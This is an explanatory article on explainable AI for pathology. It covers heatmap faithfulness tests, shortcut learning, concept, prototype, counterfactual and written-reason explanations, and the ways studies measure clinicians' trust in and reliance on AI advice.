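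The same team also tested heatmaps against measured gene activity instead of against the model. They used four breast cancer slides with spatial transcriptomics data, which record each gene's activity at many points across the tissue. They trained a model on a gene's total activity in each small area of a slide, without giving it the point-by-point measurements, and then checked whether its heatmaps matched those measurements. For the gene *FASN*, maps from LRP, integrated gradients and "Single" correlated with the measurements at 0.54 to 0.78 on three of the four slides. On the fourth, the correlations were moderate for integrated gradients and "Single" and lower for LRP. For a second gene, *ERBB2*, correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.64. Attention maps consistently had lower correlations. Four slides are too few to establish much, but agreement with an independent measurement is better evidence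 that a map reflects real biology than a pathologist finding it convincing.

### When removing tissue misleads the model

Deletion tests share a weakness with occlusion. If the software covers glands with a black square, which resembles nothing in the training data, researchers may mistake the square's effect on the output for the effect of removing the glands.

One answer is a test called Remove and Retrain (ROAR), in which researchers blank out the regions that the heatmap ranks highest in all the images, train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure how much accuracy it loses. Blank areas are then a normal part of the training data. But Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Occlusion* that the shape of the blank area can leak information. If it always follows the outline of a gland, the new network can learn to recognise the outline, and the test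 will understate how much the missing tissue mattered. They used Remove and Debias (ROAD) instead, which reduces the leak.

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that their test avoids the problem because it removes tiles from the slide without replacing them. They also trained their models on random samples of 2,048 tiles per slide, so incomplete slides were normal input. This argument is good for the early steps of the test but weaker for the later ones, because a deletion test doesn't preserve the natural mixture of tissue the way a random sample roughly does. Once 95% of the tiles are gone, the rest may be all tumour or all fat, and the training data may contain no slide like that. At the last step no tiles remain, and the software gives the model an array of zeros.

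The test may also favour "Single". By the end of the lowest-first run, the model receives only the few top-ranked tiles, and "Single" ranks tiles by the model's output when it receives each one alone. Attention's poor result would still hold, because it also did worse than LRP and integrated gradients, but the order among the top three is less certain than the ranks suggest.

### When methods disagree on one slide

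Different kinds of heatmap may highlight different areas of the same slide. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues compared three heatmaps for one model's prediction on a kidney cancer slide. LRP and "Single" marked similar areas as evidence of high risk, while the attention map marked considerably different structures.

Innani and colleagues argue that if Grad-CAM, LRP and a perturbation test all highlight the same region, the evidence for that region is stronger. In their view, disagreement means that either one method has produced an artefact or the model's reasoning is ambiguous, and a pathologist should review the case. They recommend publishing at least one gradient-based map and one perturbation-based map together. This is sensible, but methods can also disagree because they measure different things. On the three-tile slide, attention ranks tile 1 first and occlusion ranks tile 2 first, and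 neither is wrong. Even when every method highlights the tumour, the model may be responding to something irrelevant inside it.

Krebs and colleagues found that explanation methods disagreed when they looked for a faster replacement for occlusion, which took about 27 minutes on a single slide. Their model finds prostate cancer tile by tile and classified all 87 test slides correctly. They compared occlusion with LRP and with three related methods, CAM, Grad-CAM++ and HiResCAM, which build their maps from the network's last feature maps. On the faithfulness test, all three beat occlusion, and LRP came last. LRP had come near the top in the study by Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, but there the methods ranked whole tiles in slide-level models, while here they ranked pixels inside a tile, so how well a method does in one kind of model is a poor guide to how it will do in another.

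They then gave maps from CAM and HiResCAM to an experienced pathologist, without showing him the occlusion maps. He judged that both methods detected the known patterns of cancer. CAM was more sensitive to densely packed nuclei. HiResCAM was more sensitive to single chains of nuclei and to large nuclei with a pale halo, and it produced many more false positives. A pathologist who had seen only the CAM maps would have formed a different idea of what the model responds to than one who had seen only the HiResCAM maps.

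The team chose HiResCAM partly because its maps most resembled the old occlusion maps, which earlier work had found meaningful to pathologists. CAM and Grad-CAM++ had scored higher on faithfulness when the test removed larger shares of the image. The choice is reasonable for a working tool, and it shows how a developer can end up choosing a display partly for its plausibility.

### Pen marks and scanner traces

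A heatmap is most useful when the misleading cue sits in one place. If pen ink produced the score, a faithful map will highlight the ink, and a pathologist will see at once that something is wrong. Innani and colleagues recommend using location maps to confirm that a model responds to tumour or dividing cells and not to pen marks or tissue folds.

The check works only if the map is faithful. Suppose a tile with a pen mark has an attention weight of 0.1 and an evidence value of +20. It adds 2 to the score, more than any tile in the worked example, but would be as dim as tile 3 on the attention map. A reader who saw dim ink and bright tumour on the map would be fairly confident, but wrong, that the ink had little effect on the score.

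Scanner traces are harder to identify from a heatmap, because a faint colour cast from one hospital's scanner covers the whole slide and leaves no distinct patch to mark. The heatmap will highlight ordinary tissue instead, perhaps where the cast is strongest. A deletion test doesn't help much either, because the tiles left after the software removes others still carry the trace. Boge and Mosig describe a comparable failure in radiology, where a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays learned to recognise the signature of a device in an emergency room. Pneumonia was much more common among the patients there, so the signature helped the model on that hospital's images but would have been useless elsewhere.

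To catch a cue like this, a researcher has to change a property of the whole image rather than one region of it. They could shift the slide's colours to imitate a different stain or scanner and check whether the output changes. They could also run the model on slides from a hospital whose data wasn't used in training.

### The right tissue for the wrong reason

Real tissue can also be a misleading cue. *Artificial Intelligence Models for the Detection of Microsatellite Instability from Whole-Slide Imaging*, a review of tools for colorectal cancer, describes a bias that arises when a type of cell often occurs alongside the label. The model then learns to recognise that cell type instead of the target. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and it is especially likely when the target is a mutation that nobody can see.

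Dawood, Branson and colleagues published a large study of the problem in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in March 2026. They compared leading methods for predicting biomarkers from tissue images, using samples from more than 8,000 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to a statement from the University of Warwick, where the work took place, republished by Technology Networks as *AI Cancer Tools Risk "Shortcut Learning"*. (A biomarker here is a molecular feature of the tumour, such as a mutation, that can guide treatment.) The models often had high overall accuracy, but it fell substantially when the team tested them within narrower groups, such as only high-grade breast cancers or only tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI).

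Their example is the gene *BRAF*, whose mutations often occur in tumours that also have MSI. A model can therefore predict the mutation from signs of MSI. In an invented set of 1,000 tumours, 200 have MSI, and 150 of those carry the *BRAF* mutation. Of the other 800, only 50 carry it. A model that detects MSI perfectly, and predicts the mutation from that alone, will correctly classify 150 of the 200 mutated tumours and 750 of the 800 unmutated ones. But it will wrongly label all 50 unmutated tumours with MSI as mutated, and miss all 50 mutations in tumours without MSI.

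A heatmap probably would not have exposed this. The tissue that suggests MSI is in or around the tumour, where a pathologist would also expect signs of a *BRAF* mutation. A faithful map would highlight that tissue, and removing it would lower the score, so the map would pass both a visual inspection and a deletion test. The fault lies in a relationship between two biomarkers across many patients, which a map of one slide cannot show. Even if the *BRAF* model's maps matched those of a model trained to predict MSI, that would be weak evidence, because the two conditions might really produce changes in the same cells. Testing the *BRAF* model on MSI tumours alone shows, without a heatmap, whether it detects the mutation itself or only MSI.

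The same study points to a simpler shortcut. For certain predictions, the AI systems reached just over 80% accuracy, against about 75% from tumour grade alone, which pathologists already record. A model that had mostly learned to recognise high-grade tumour would be nearly as accurate as these systems, and its heatmaps would highlight high-grade tumour, which would seem sensible to a pathologist.

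Heatmaps can help to find a shortcut when it leads the model to rely on a different part of the slide. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues studied a model that predicts HPV infection in head and neck cancer. They used LRP to select the most relevant tenth of each HPV-positive slide, counted the cells there by type and grouped the slides by the result. In one group, the highlighted tissue had many inflammatory cells inside the tumour, a known sign of HPV. In another, many of the inflammatory cells were outside the tumour, and every slide came from the tonsil. HPV-related tumours often arise in the tonsil, so the model may have been recognising the organ. The heatmaps alone would have shown only patches of inflammation. The researchers suspected a shortcut because they had also counted the cells and knew where each sample came from.

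Another group included five HPV-positive slides on which the pathologist found no typical signs of the virus and some features typical of HPV-negative tumours. The researchers suggest that the model may have identified patterns the pathologist did not recognise. It may equally have found another shortcut, and the maps can't show which. For the tonsil group, the clear next step is to test the model only on tonsil tumours, some with HPV and some without.

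## Explanations that give a reason as well as a place

The heatmaps of HPV-positive tumours highlighted patches of inflamed tissue, but the researchers had to work out for themselves what the model was responding to there. Some tools try to explain this by naming the tissue features behind an output, showing earlier cases that the model treats as similar, altering the tissue image so that the output changes, or attaching a written reason.

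### Naming the features

A concept bottleneck model makes its prediction in two stages. A network $g$ turns the image $x$ into scores for a list of named features, called concepts. In pathology these might include necrosis (dead tissue) or cribriform glands, which have several round holes, like a sieve. A second function $f$ then calculates the diagnosis from those scores and nothing else:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

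If $f$ is simple, a pathologist can work through it by hand. They can also correct a score they disagree with and see whether the diagnosis changes.

Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025), in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, describe GleasonXAI, a model of this kind. An ordinary grading model predicts Gleason pattern 3, 4 or 5 directly. GleasonXAI first gives every pixel a probability for each named feature, then adds up the probabilities of the features that belong to the same pattern. In an invented example, a pixel has probabilities of 0.35 for poorly formed glands, 0.20 for cribriform glands and 0.05 for glomeruloid glands, which have a tuft of cells inside. All three belong to pattern 4, so the pixel's probability of pattern 4 is 0.60. The display colours each area by its most likely feature, so the pathologist sees "poorly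 formed glands" where a heatmap would show only red.

The model needed a lot of expert labelling. Fifty-four pathologists from ten countries labelled 1,015 images of tissue microarray cores, which are small discs of tissue from many patients mounted together on one slide. Three pathologists marked the features in each image. On test images, the model's areas for each Gleason pattern overlapped with the pathologists' areas with a Dice score of 0.713, where 1 is perfect overlap. Models trained directly on the patterns scored 0.691, so naming the features did not reduce accuracy on this task.

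The pathologists often disagreed about which features an image contained. Mittmann and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. The average was 0.61 for individual glands and 0.50 for poorly formed glands, but only 0.18 for compressed glands and 0.15 for single cells. A majority vote would have discarded much of this disagreement, so the team trained the model on the share of votes instead. If two pathologists call an area poorly formed glands and one calls it cribriform, the targets are two-thirds and one-third.

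Even so, the model handled rare features badly. Comedonecrosis, in which dead cells fill the centre of a nest of tumour, matters for judging a patient's risk, but it was never the model's most likely feature for any area, so a display that shows only the top feature would never show it. Annotators often labelled the same pixels "solid groups of tumour cells", which also belongs to pattern 5, so the model can get the grade right but give the wrong reason for it.

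The annotators received areas already outlined for a particular Gleason pattern and chose features to explain it, although they could disagree. Their labels may therefore partly describe how pathologists justify someone else's grade, which may differ from how they reach their own.

GleasonXAI's last step is faithful because the grade is exactly the sum of the feature probabilities. In a bottleneck model that learns its second stage, small differences between concept scores can carry information that the concept names don't convey, and a fixed sum prevents the second stage from learning to use it. But the network that finds the features is as opaque as any other. If it labels glands as poorly formed because the image is slightly blurred, the explanation will be wrong even though the sum is correct. A pathologist can at least check whether the glands in that area are poorly formed, but would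 need to look carefully, since the model assigned that label to only 44% of the pixels where most annotators had chosen it.

A developer who already has a trained model can test it for concepts afterwards. A well-known method is TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors:

1. The developer collects tiles that show the concept and tiles that don't, and records the model's embedding $h$ of each.
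2. Software fits a straight boundary between the two groups. The direction $v$, at right angles to the boundary, points towards the concept.
3. For each tile from the class under study, the software calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the class score $s_c$:

$$S = \nabla_h\, s_c(h) \cdot v$$

4. The TCAV score is the proportion of tiles for which $S$ is positive.

Innani and colleagues suggest supporting a prediction of Gleason 4 with a score for cribriform architecture. If a step towards "cribriform" raised the pattern 4 score on 85 of 100 tiles, the TCAV score would be 0.85. The TCAV score doesn't measure how much the concept raised the pattern 4 score, and it describes the model's behaviour on a class of tiles rather than why it flagged a particular slide. It also depends on the examples. If all the cribriform tiles came from one hospital, $v$ may partly represent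 that hospital's stain. The test also can't find a concept that nobody thought to list, which is a serious limitation when the worry is that the model relies on a shortcut.

### Showing similar cases

Pathologists already compare difficult tissue with pictures in textbooks, and a tool can also provide examples for comparison. Plass and colleagues describe prototypes, which are representative examples, either real training images or synthetic ones, of each class the model predicts. Their review's running example is a tool that counts nuclei containing Ki-67, a protein found in dividing cells. Prototypes could show a typical positive nucleus and a typical negative one, so that a pathologist can see roughly where the model separates positive from negative.

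Prototypes illustrate a class, whereas retrieval looks for earlier cases that resemble the current one. The software compares the embedding $h$ of the current tile with the embedding $h_i$ of every tile in an archive, often by cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(h, h_i) = \frac{h \cdot h_i}{\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert h_i \rVert}$$

A tool can explain a flagged biopsy by showing the most similar earlier biopsies with their diagnoses. These might be five biopsies with small crowded glands, four of them cancerous.

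Whether such cases explain the output depends on how the model works. Some models calculate their prediction from the tile's similarity to stored prototypes, so the comparison is part of the calculation. If the software looks for similar cases only after the model has made its prediction, those cases may have little to do with the prediction. Suppose an embedding has just two numbers, one that mostly reflects stain colour and one that reflects gland shape, and the classifier uses only the gland-shape number, predicting cancer when it is positive.

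| Tile | Stain | Gland shape | Similarity to current tile | Model's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current tile | 10 | +1 | – | Cancer |
| Archive tile A | 10 | −1 | 0.98 | Benign |
| Archive tile B | 2 | +1 | 0.93 | Cancer |

The search ranks A first because its stain matches that of the current tile, although the model treats A as the opposite of that tile. A pathologist who saw only A would learn nothing about why the model classified the current tile as cancer.

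Even with a good match, the pathologist has to guess which shared feature matters, since two tiles can both have crowded glands, inflammation and a pink background. A search for the nearest cases always returns some, even when nothing in the archive closely resembles the current slide. Showing the similarity scores would help only if the user knew what counts as a low score.

Similar cases take little work to produce if the archive already has reliable diagnoses, and they are easy to look at. Checking that the model treats them alike takes more work. A developer could remove the closest prototypes from a model that relies on them and see whether its output changes, or alter the stain with software and see whether the retrieved cases stay the same.

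### Redrawing the tissue

A counterfactual explanation shows how the input would have to change, ideally as little as possible, for the model to give a different answer. For example, a pathologist might see a tumour tile that the model classes as having microsatellite instability (MSI, the repair fault described earlier) next to a version of the same tile altered so that the model classes it as not having MSI. Any difference between the two may be something the model relies on.

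Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, generate such images with a system called MoPaDi. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise from images and can then build a realistic image out of noise. The system redraws a tile as follows:

1. An encoder summarises the tile as 512 numbers, $z$. The diffusion model also converts the tile into a noise pattern, $x_T$, which preserves much of the detail that $z$ leaves out.
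2. The software finds the direction in which a change to $z$ would raise the classifier's score for the other class fastest:

$$d = \nabla_z\, s_c(z)$$

3. It moves $z$ in that direction by an amount that depends on a chosen strength, $\alpha$:

$$\hat{z} = z + 512\,\alpha\, d$$

4. The diffusion model $D$ draws a new tile from the changed summary and the original noise:

$$\hat{x} = D(x_T, \hat{z})$$

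Repeating this with larger values of $\alpha$ produces a series in which the tissue gradually changes. For slide-level models, the team did this for the five tiles that contributed most to each slide's prediction. They used the same values of $\alpha$ for every tile, high enough to change the classifier's prediction for most of them, so the last image in a series generally shows more than the smallest change needed to alter the prediction. These are predictions for individual tiles, and the prediction for the whole slide might stay the same.

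Three board-certified pathologists reviewed 52 of these series for the colorectal MSI model and ticked the features they saw in the first and last images. When the software pushed tiles towards MSI, the glands broke down, solid sheets of tumour became more prominent and mucus increased, all of which are known signs of MSI. Pushing tiles the other way restored the glands and reduced the mucus. However, the pathologists chose from a prepared checklist of relevant features, which made it easier to recognise expected changes than to report unexpected ones.

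The synthetic images also looked fairly convincing. In a separate blinded test, three pathologists and a trainee judged 150 real and 150 synthetic tiles, and mistook the synthetic ones for real 41.7% of the time. Realism matters because a classifier might change its prediction in response to a flaw in the synthetic image. Žigutytė and colleagues checked for this by training three other classifiers on features from different networks. The new classifiers' predictions also moved in the intended direction as the strength of the image changes increased.

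One result that looked wrong may be the most useful for someone deciding whether to trust a model. The team redrew tiles of squamous cell lung cancer until a classifier classified them as adenocarcinoma. Some of the redrawn tiles still had squamous features that would be unusual in adenocarcinoma. The classifier changed its answer despite these features, so it was probably giving more weight to something else, which a heatmap over the same tumour could not have shown.

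Counterfactuals can also expose a cue that covers the whole slide, such as a scanner's colour cast. Many of the redrawn MSI tiles changed colour as well as structure, so the team measured how much of the change in score came from each. They made two hybrids of every pair of images. One, $x_{\text{style}}$, had the original tissue structure with the new colours, and the other, $x_{\text{morph}}$, had the new structure with the original colours. If $f$ is the classifier's score, $x$ the original tile and $x_{\text{cf}}$ the redrawn one, the contribution of colour is the average of its effect on the old structure and on the new:

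$$\varphi_{\text{style}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(f(x_{\text{style}}) - f(x)\big) + \big(f(x_{\text{cf}}) - f(x_{\text{morph}})\big)\Big]$$

The rest of the change is attributed to structure. Across 108 patients, pushing tiles towards MSI raised the score by a median of 8.9, with median contributions of 7.4 from structure and 1.1 from colour. The split is approximate because stain-transfer software can't separate colour from structure perfectly, but it lets developers estimate how much each contributes, which they could otherwise only guess.

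A weakness of counterfactuals is that they usually change several features at once. In the MSI images, the glands, the mucus and the number of immune cells all changed. Together these changes were enough to change the answer, but some of them may appear only because the diffusion model learned that those features tend to occur together. To find out which changes mattered, someone would have to make them one at a time.

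The quality of a counterfactual also depends on the classifier. The MSI model had an area under the curve (AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) of 0.73, and 0.67 on frozen tissue from another collection. Žigutytė and colleagues therefore treat its counterfactuals mainly as an audit of the model and not as evidence about the biology of MSI. They also had to train a separate diffusion model for each dataset, and the classifiers they explained use features from the same system, so a hospital could not simply apply the method to a product it had bought. It is not yet clear whether counterfactuals help pathologists more than heatmaps do, and the team names this comparison as an important next step.

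### Writing out the reason

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Given an image patch from a lymph node, it can write that the patch contains irregular glands where there should be only lymphocytes, and that this suggests spread from a tumour. This kind of explanation looks most like what a colleague would offer, but it is also the hardest to connect to the calculation behind the output.

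In *Pathology-CoT*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to base such explanations on how pathologists work. They recorded eight pathologists at Stanford searching 137 slides for colorectal cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. The recordings contained about 257 changes of view per slide, many of them accidental or made in passing. Software kept the views that looked deliberate, such as those where the pathologist stayed still for more than one second or panned for more than two. According to Live Science's *AI trained to 'think' like human pathologists*, which covered the version published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026, the researchers also compared the selected regions with eye-tracking data to check that the pathologists had been looking there.

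The recordings show where the pathologists looked but not why, so the team gave a vision-language model each region, the task and, where available, a transcript of what the pathologist had said aloud. The model drafted a reason for zooming in and a description of the findings. Two other pathologists then accepted, edited or rejected each draft. They left more than 80% of the text unchanged.

A language model drafted a possible reason why an expert had looked at a region, and someone other than that expert approved it. The reviewers could judge whether the reason was sensible, but they could not directly check whether it was the expert's actual reason. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the drafts may have influenced the reviewers, a form of anchoring bias. The high acceptance rate could mean that the drafts were good, or that reviewers found it easier to approve a plausible draft than to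 write a new one.

The finished tool, Pathology-o3, uses two models. YOLOv8, an object detector trained on the recordings, proposes boxes on a low-resolution view of the slide. A vision-language model then receives a close-up of each box, writes its findings and combines them into a diagnosis. Wang and colleagues state that the second model does not have to justify the choice of region, because the detector alone makes that choice. If the text beside a box mentions pale clusters of cells, those clusters may or may not be what caused the detector to draw the box. It is easy to mistake the text for the detector's reason. In one example, the paper attributes a written finding to the detector, which outputs only boxes.

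The text is a more plausible explanation of the diagnosis because the model writes its findings before it reaches a conclusion, though it could still ignore them. Wang and colleagues found that changing the order in which the model received the regions made little difference, while raising the maximum number it could inspect improved its results. These tests show that the model uses the regions, but not whether it uses its written findings. Researchers could test this by deleting or reversing a finding before the final step and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

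The tool detected cancer in every positive slide in the Stanford test set and in 97.6% of the positive slides in a Swedish set of 321. The other reported figures are less reliable. If the tool missed no cancers at Stanford, its stated accuracy of 75.4% and precision of 84.5% can't both be right. All its errors would be false alarms, which would make up 24.6% of all slides but 15.5% of flagged slides, so the tool would have had to flag more slides than there were. There are no results yet for pathologists using the tool, but Live Science reports that the team's next experiment will compare their work with and without it.

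Other developers have left more of the reasoning to language models. *CPathAgent* (2025) describes a training set in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote step-by-step reasoning from image crops and fragments of the pathology report. The crops followed viewing paths generated by software rather than recorded from pathologists. A model that has seen part of the report can write reasoning that reaches the known answer, even if the image alone would not have led to it. Training on such text teaches a tool to write reasoning that sounds right. The approach can also produce text on a large scale. *Patho-R1* (2026), for example, reports a pathology model trained on 500,000 samples of written reasoning.

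### How the four compare

The explanation "The software flagged this region because the glands are poorly formed" is correct only if the glands are poorly formed and this raised the score. A pathologist can usually check only the first condition from the screen.

| Explanation | Faithfulness to the model | What a pathologist can check | Expert time needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept bottleneck | Exact from features to grade if the last step is a fixed sum; unknown from pixels to features | Whether the named feature is present | High: experts mark features in every training image |
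| Concept test after training | Shows sensitivity to a direction that may stand for more than the concept | Little on a single slide | A set of examples for each concept |
| Similar cases | Good only if the model uses the comparison to make its prediction | Whether the cases look alike, and their diagnoses | Low if the archive has reliable diagnoses |
| Counterfactual image | Shows that the combined changes alter the score, but not which of them matters | What changed, and whether it makes medical sense | No new labels, but experts have to interpret the images |
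| Written reason | Unknown until someone tests whether the text affects the output | Whether the description fits the tissue | Moderate if experts only review drafts |

Wang and colleagues' two testers took an average of 17 or 18 seconds to review a draft explanation, against about 96 seconds to choose a region and type an explanation from scratch. At those rates, all 5,222 exchanges in the dataset would take about 25 hours instead of 139. GleasonXAI's labels took far more organisation, with dozens of pathologists marking features by hand, but they support a stronger claim because the model calculates the grade from those features.

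An accurate description can mislead in a way that a vague heatmap does not. If the text correctly describes irregular glands, a pathologist who confirms this may reasonably trust the diagnosis more. But the same description could accompany a diagnosis that the model based on the stain. With GleasonXAI, confirming the feature does support the grade, since the features belong to that grade by definition.

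Concept models are the strongest choice when pathologists can already name the features that matter, as they can in Gleason grading. They are less suited to mutations and other targets that nobody can see, because the useful features may have no names, so experts can't label them in advance. Counterfactuals can work without labels prepared in advance, by showing a change first and letting the pathologist name it afterwards. A developer would still have to change that feature alone and run the model again to confirm that it affects the score.

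## Trust, confidence and reliance: what studies measure

Changing one feature and rerunning the model shows whether an explanation describes the model accurately, but not how the explanation affects the pathologist who reads it. Researchers often call that effect a change in "trust", but they use the word for several things that can happen separately. A pathologist may rate a tool as trustworthy, feel surer of their own diagnoses, want the laboratory to buy the tool, or change a diagnosis because of it.

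### Asking people what they think

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, treat trust as an attitude, the belief that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. They measured it by asking people to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with four statements. One was "I think I can trust the AI," and another, an odd fit for software, was that the AI would keep the person's best interests in mind. They adapted the statements from older questionnaires, some of them about buyers and sellers.

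Some people trust machines more readily than others, regardless of what the machine shows them. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore measured both people's general propensity to trust and their trust in the system, using two parts of a standard questionnaire.

Diagnostic confidence is a clinician's confidence in their own answer, so researchers usually ask about it case by case. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images and to rate their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. Higher confidence is welcome only if the answers are accurate enough to justify it, and a pathologist who has made a wrong diagnosis will probably feel surer of it if the tool agrees.

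Willingness to adopt a tool is about future use. Nicolson and colleagues asked whether participants would be comfortable using this kind of software in their own practice. A pathologist could trust a tool and still decline to adopt it because it is slow or expensive.

In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 studies in which people used a working AI system with explanations. They counted how often researchers measured trust, confidence and reliance.

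| What the study measured | Usual method | Studies, out of 82 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the tool | Agreement with statements | 29 |
| Confidence in one's own decision | Rating scale | 22 |
| Intention to use the tool | Agreement with statements | 15 |
| Reliance | No usual method | 2 |

Of the review's 29 studies for trust, 20 used closed questions such as rating scales, three used only open questions, and in six, trust came up in interviews. (The review's text gives 31 studies, but its table and its breakdown by method both give 29.) When a healthcare study reports that explanations increased trust, it most likely means that people gave higher ratings.

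The count of two studies for reliance is a little misleading, because Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues define reliance as willingness to hand control to the machine, which is closer to an attitude than to behaviour. They list 15 other studies under "explanation power", meaning an explanation's ability to make the user accept a prediction. Ten of these measured what users did. Six recorded how far users changed their answers, and four mainly measured how often users agreed with the system. This is much closer to how the field usually defines reliance, but an explanation could also score highly by persuading a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis.

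### Watching what people do

Reliance is a behaviour, the extent to which a clinician's decisions follow the tool's advice. The crudest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the AI's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that this measure cannot separate reliance from cases where the person would have given the same answer without the AI. A good pathologist and a good tool will agree on most slides even if the pathologist never sees the tool's output.

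To measure reliance, researchers borrow a procedure from older work on human advice, in which the person answers alone, receives the advice and then answers again. They can then calculate the switch fraction, which is how often the person adopts the advice when their first answer differed from it. Paige Prostate is meant to be used in a similar way, with the pathologist making a diagnosis before activating the software.

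A switch is weaker evidence of reliance in pathology than in many other tasks. If a mark draws the pathologist's attention to a few glands they had overlooked, and the glands are plainly cancerous, they will change the diagnosis whatever they think of the tool. The switch fraction counts this change the same as one made only because of the tool's output.

For numerical estimates, the usual measure is weight of advice. If $\hat{y}_1$ is the person's first estimate, $\hat{y}_2$ the revised one and $\hat{y}_m$ the model's, then:

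$$\mathrm{WoA} = \frac{\hat{y}_1 - \hat{y}_2}{\hat{y}_1 - \hat{y}_m}$$

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 10% of the nuclei in a tumour contain Ki-67, a protein found in dividing cells. The tool's estimate is 30%, and the pathologist changes theirs to 25%. The weight of advice is (10 − 25) / (10 − 30), or 0.75, because they moved three-quarters of the way to the tool's estimate. A value of 0 means they kept their own estimate, and 1 means they adopted the tool's. A negative value means they moved away from the tool's estimate, and a value above 1 means they went past it.

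Weight of advice becomes meaningless when the first estimate is very close to the model's, because the ratio's denominator is nearly zero. Nicolson and colleagues therefore left out images where the two estimates were less than a week apart. They also note that many researchers call weight of advice a measure of trust, although it records only what people did.

### When following the advice is right

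None of these behavioural measures accounts for whether the advice was correct. A pathologist who accepts all of the tool's advice, including its mistakes, has a switch fraction of 100%.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept wrong advice because it comes from an automated system. It includes abandoning a correct judgement, as when a pathologist who has rightly called a biopsy benign changes the diagnosis to cancer because the software wrongly flags a region. A pathologist who suspects cancer may also drop the suspicion because the software has flagged nothing. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, lists automation bias and complacency among the causes of over-reliance. The opposite failure, under-reliance, is rejecting correct advice.

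Appropriate reliance means avoiding both. Schemmer and colleagues measure it with two rates, and both use only the cases where the person and the AI first disagreed. Relative AI reliance is the share of one's own errors that one corrects after receiving right advice:

$$\mathrm{RAIR} = \frac{\text{first answer wrong, advice right, final answer right}}{\text{first answer wrong, advice right}}$$

Relative self-reliance is the share of one's own correct answers that one keeps against wrong advice:

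$$\mathrm{RSR} = \frac{\text{first answer right, advice wrong, final answer right}}{\text{first answer right, advice wrong}}$$

Both measures run from 0 to 1. Someone who accepts all advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who ignores all of it scores the reverse.

### One hundred cases

Suppose a pathologist judges whether each of 100 biopsies shows cancer and, working alone, gets 80 right. The AI is right on 15 of the 20 cases the pathologist gets wrong and wrong on 5 of the 80 the pathologist gets right, so its accuracy is 90%. The two disagree on those 15 and 5 cases, 20 in total, and agree on the other 80, where both are right on 75 and both are wrong on 5.

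Without explanations, the pathologist accepts 9 of the 15 corrections and 1 of the 5 wrong suggestions. With explanations, they accept 12 and 4.

| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final accuracy | 80 + 9 − 1 = 88% | 80 + 12 − 4 = 88% |
| Agreement fraction | 90% | 96% |
| Switch fraction | 10 of 20 (50%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Own errors corrected (RAIR) | 9 of 15 (60%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
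| Own correct answers kept (RSR) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

The two rates show that the pathologist became more willing to accept both correct and incorrect advice. The three extra corrections offset the three extra mistakes, so a researcher who measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations did nothing, while one who measured only switching would report a large gain in reliance. The effects on patients may not balance, however. If the corrections removed false alarms and the new mistakes were missed cancers, the explanations did harm even though accuracy stayed the same.

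Always accepting the AI's answer would have given 90%, which is better than either result. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) recommends comparing people's results with the best result possible from combining their first answers with the AI's. In this example that is also 90%, because the AI is right in 15 of the 20 disagreements and nothing in the two answers shows which 15. To do better, the pathologist needs some other clue to whether the AI is right in a particular case. If an explanation always made this clear, the pathologist would accept all 15 corrections, reject all 5 wrong suggestions and reach 95%. This potential gain is the strongest practical case for explanations, but the explanations in the example do not produce it.

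A similar trade-off appears in the data from *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024). People who saw explanations with examples corrected more of their own errors than people who saw only the important features, but they kept fewer of their correct answers than people who saw no explanation. The estimates are imprecise, and the second difference could be anywhere from 1.0% to 24.6%.

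The two rates also leave out five of the 100 cases because the pathologist and the AI agree on them, even though both are wrong. A pathologist who was unsure about one of these cases might have ordered another stain if the software hadn't agreed with the wrong answer.

Numerical advice is rarely just right or wrong, so Nicolson and colleagues ask whether the model's estimate was closer to the truth than the person's first one. If it was, they count moving towards it as appropriate, and if it wasn't, as over-reliance. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off for a "correct" estimate but can give strange results. In the Ki-67 example, suppose the true figure is 18%. The pathologist's 10% is closer than the tool's 30%, so a move from 10% to 15% counts as over-reliance, even though it cuts the error from 8 percentage points to 3. Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that they are measuring whether the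 behaviour was justified, not whether the estimate improved.

### Why ratings and behaviour come apart

Schemmer and colleagues tested explanations on 199 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone saw the AI's verdict, and about half also saw which words had influenced it, how strongly and in which direction. Those shown the words corrected 38.9% of their own errors when the AI's advice was right, compared with 29.6% for the others, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The two groups' average trust ratings were nearly the same, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7, so a study that used only the questionnaire would have found no effect.

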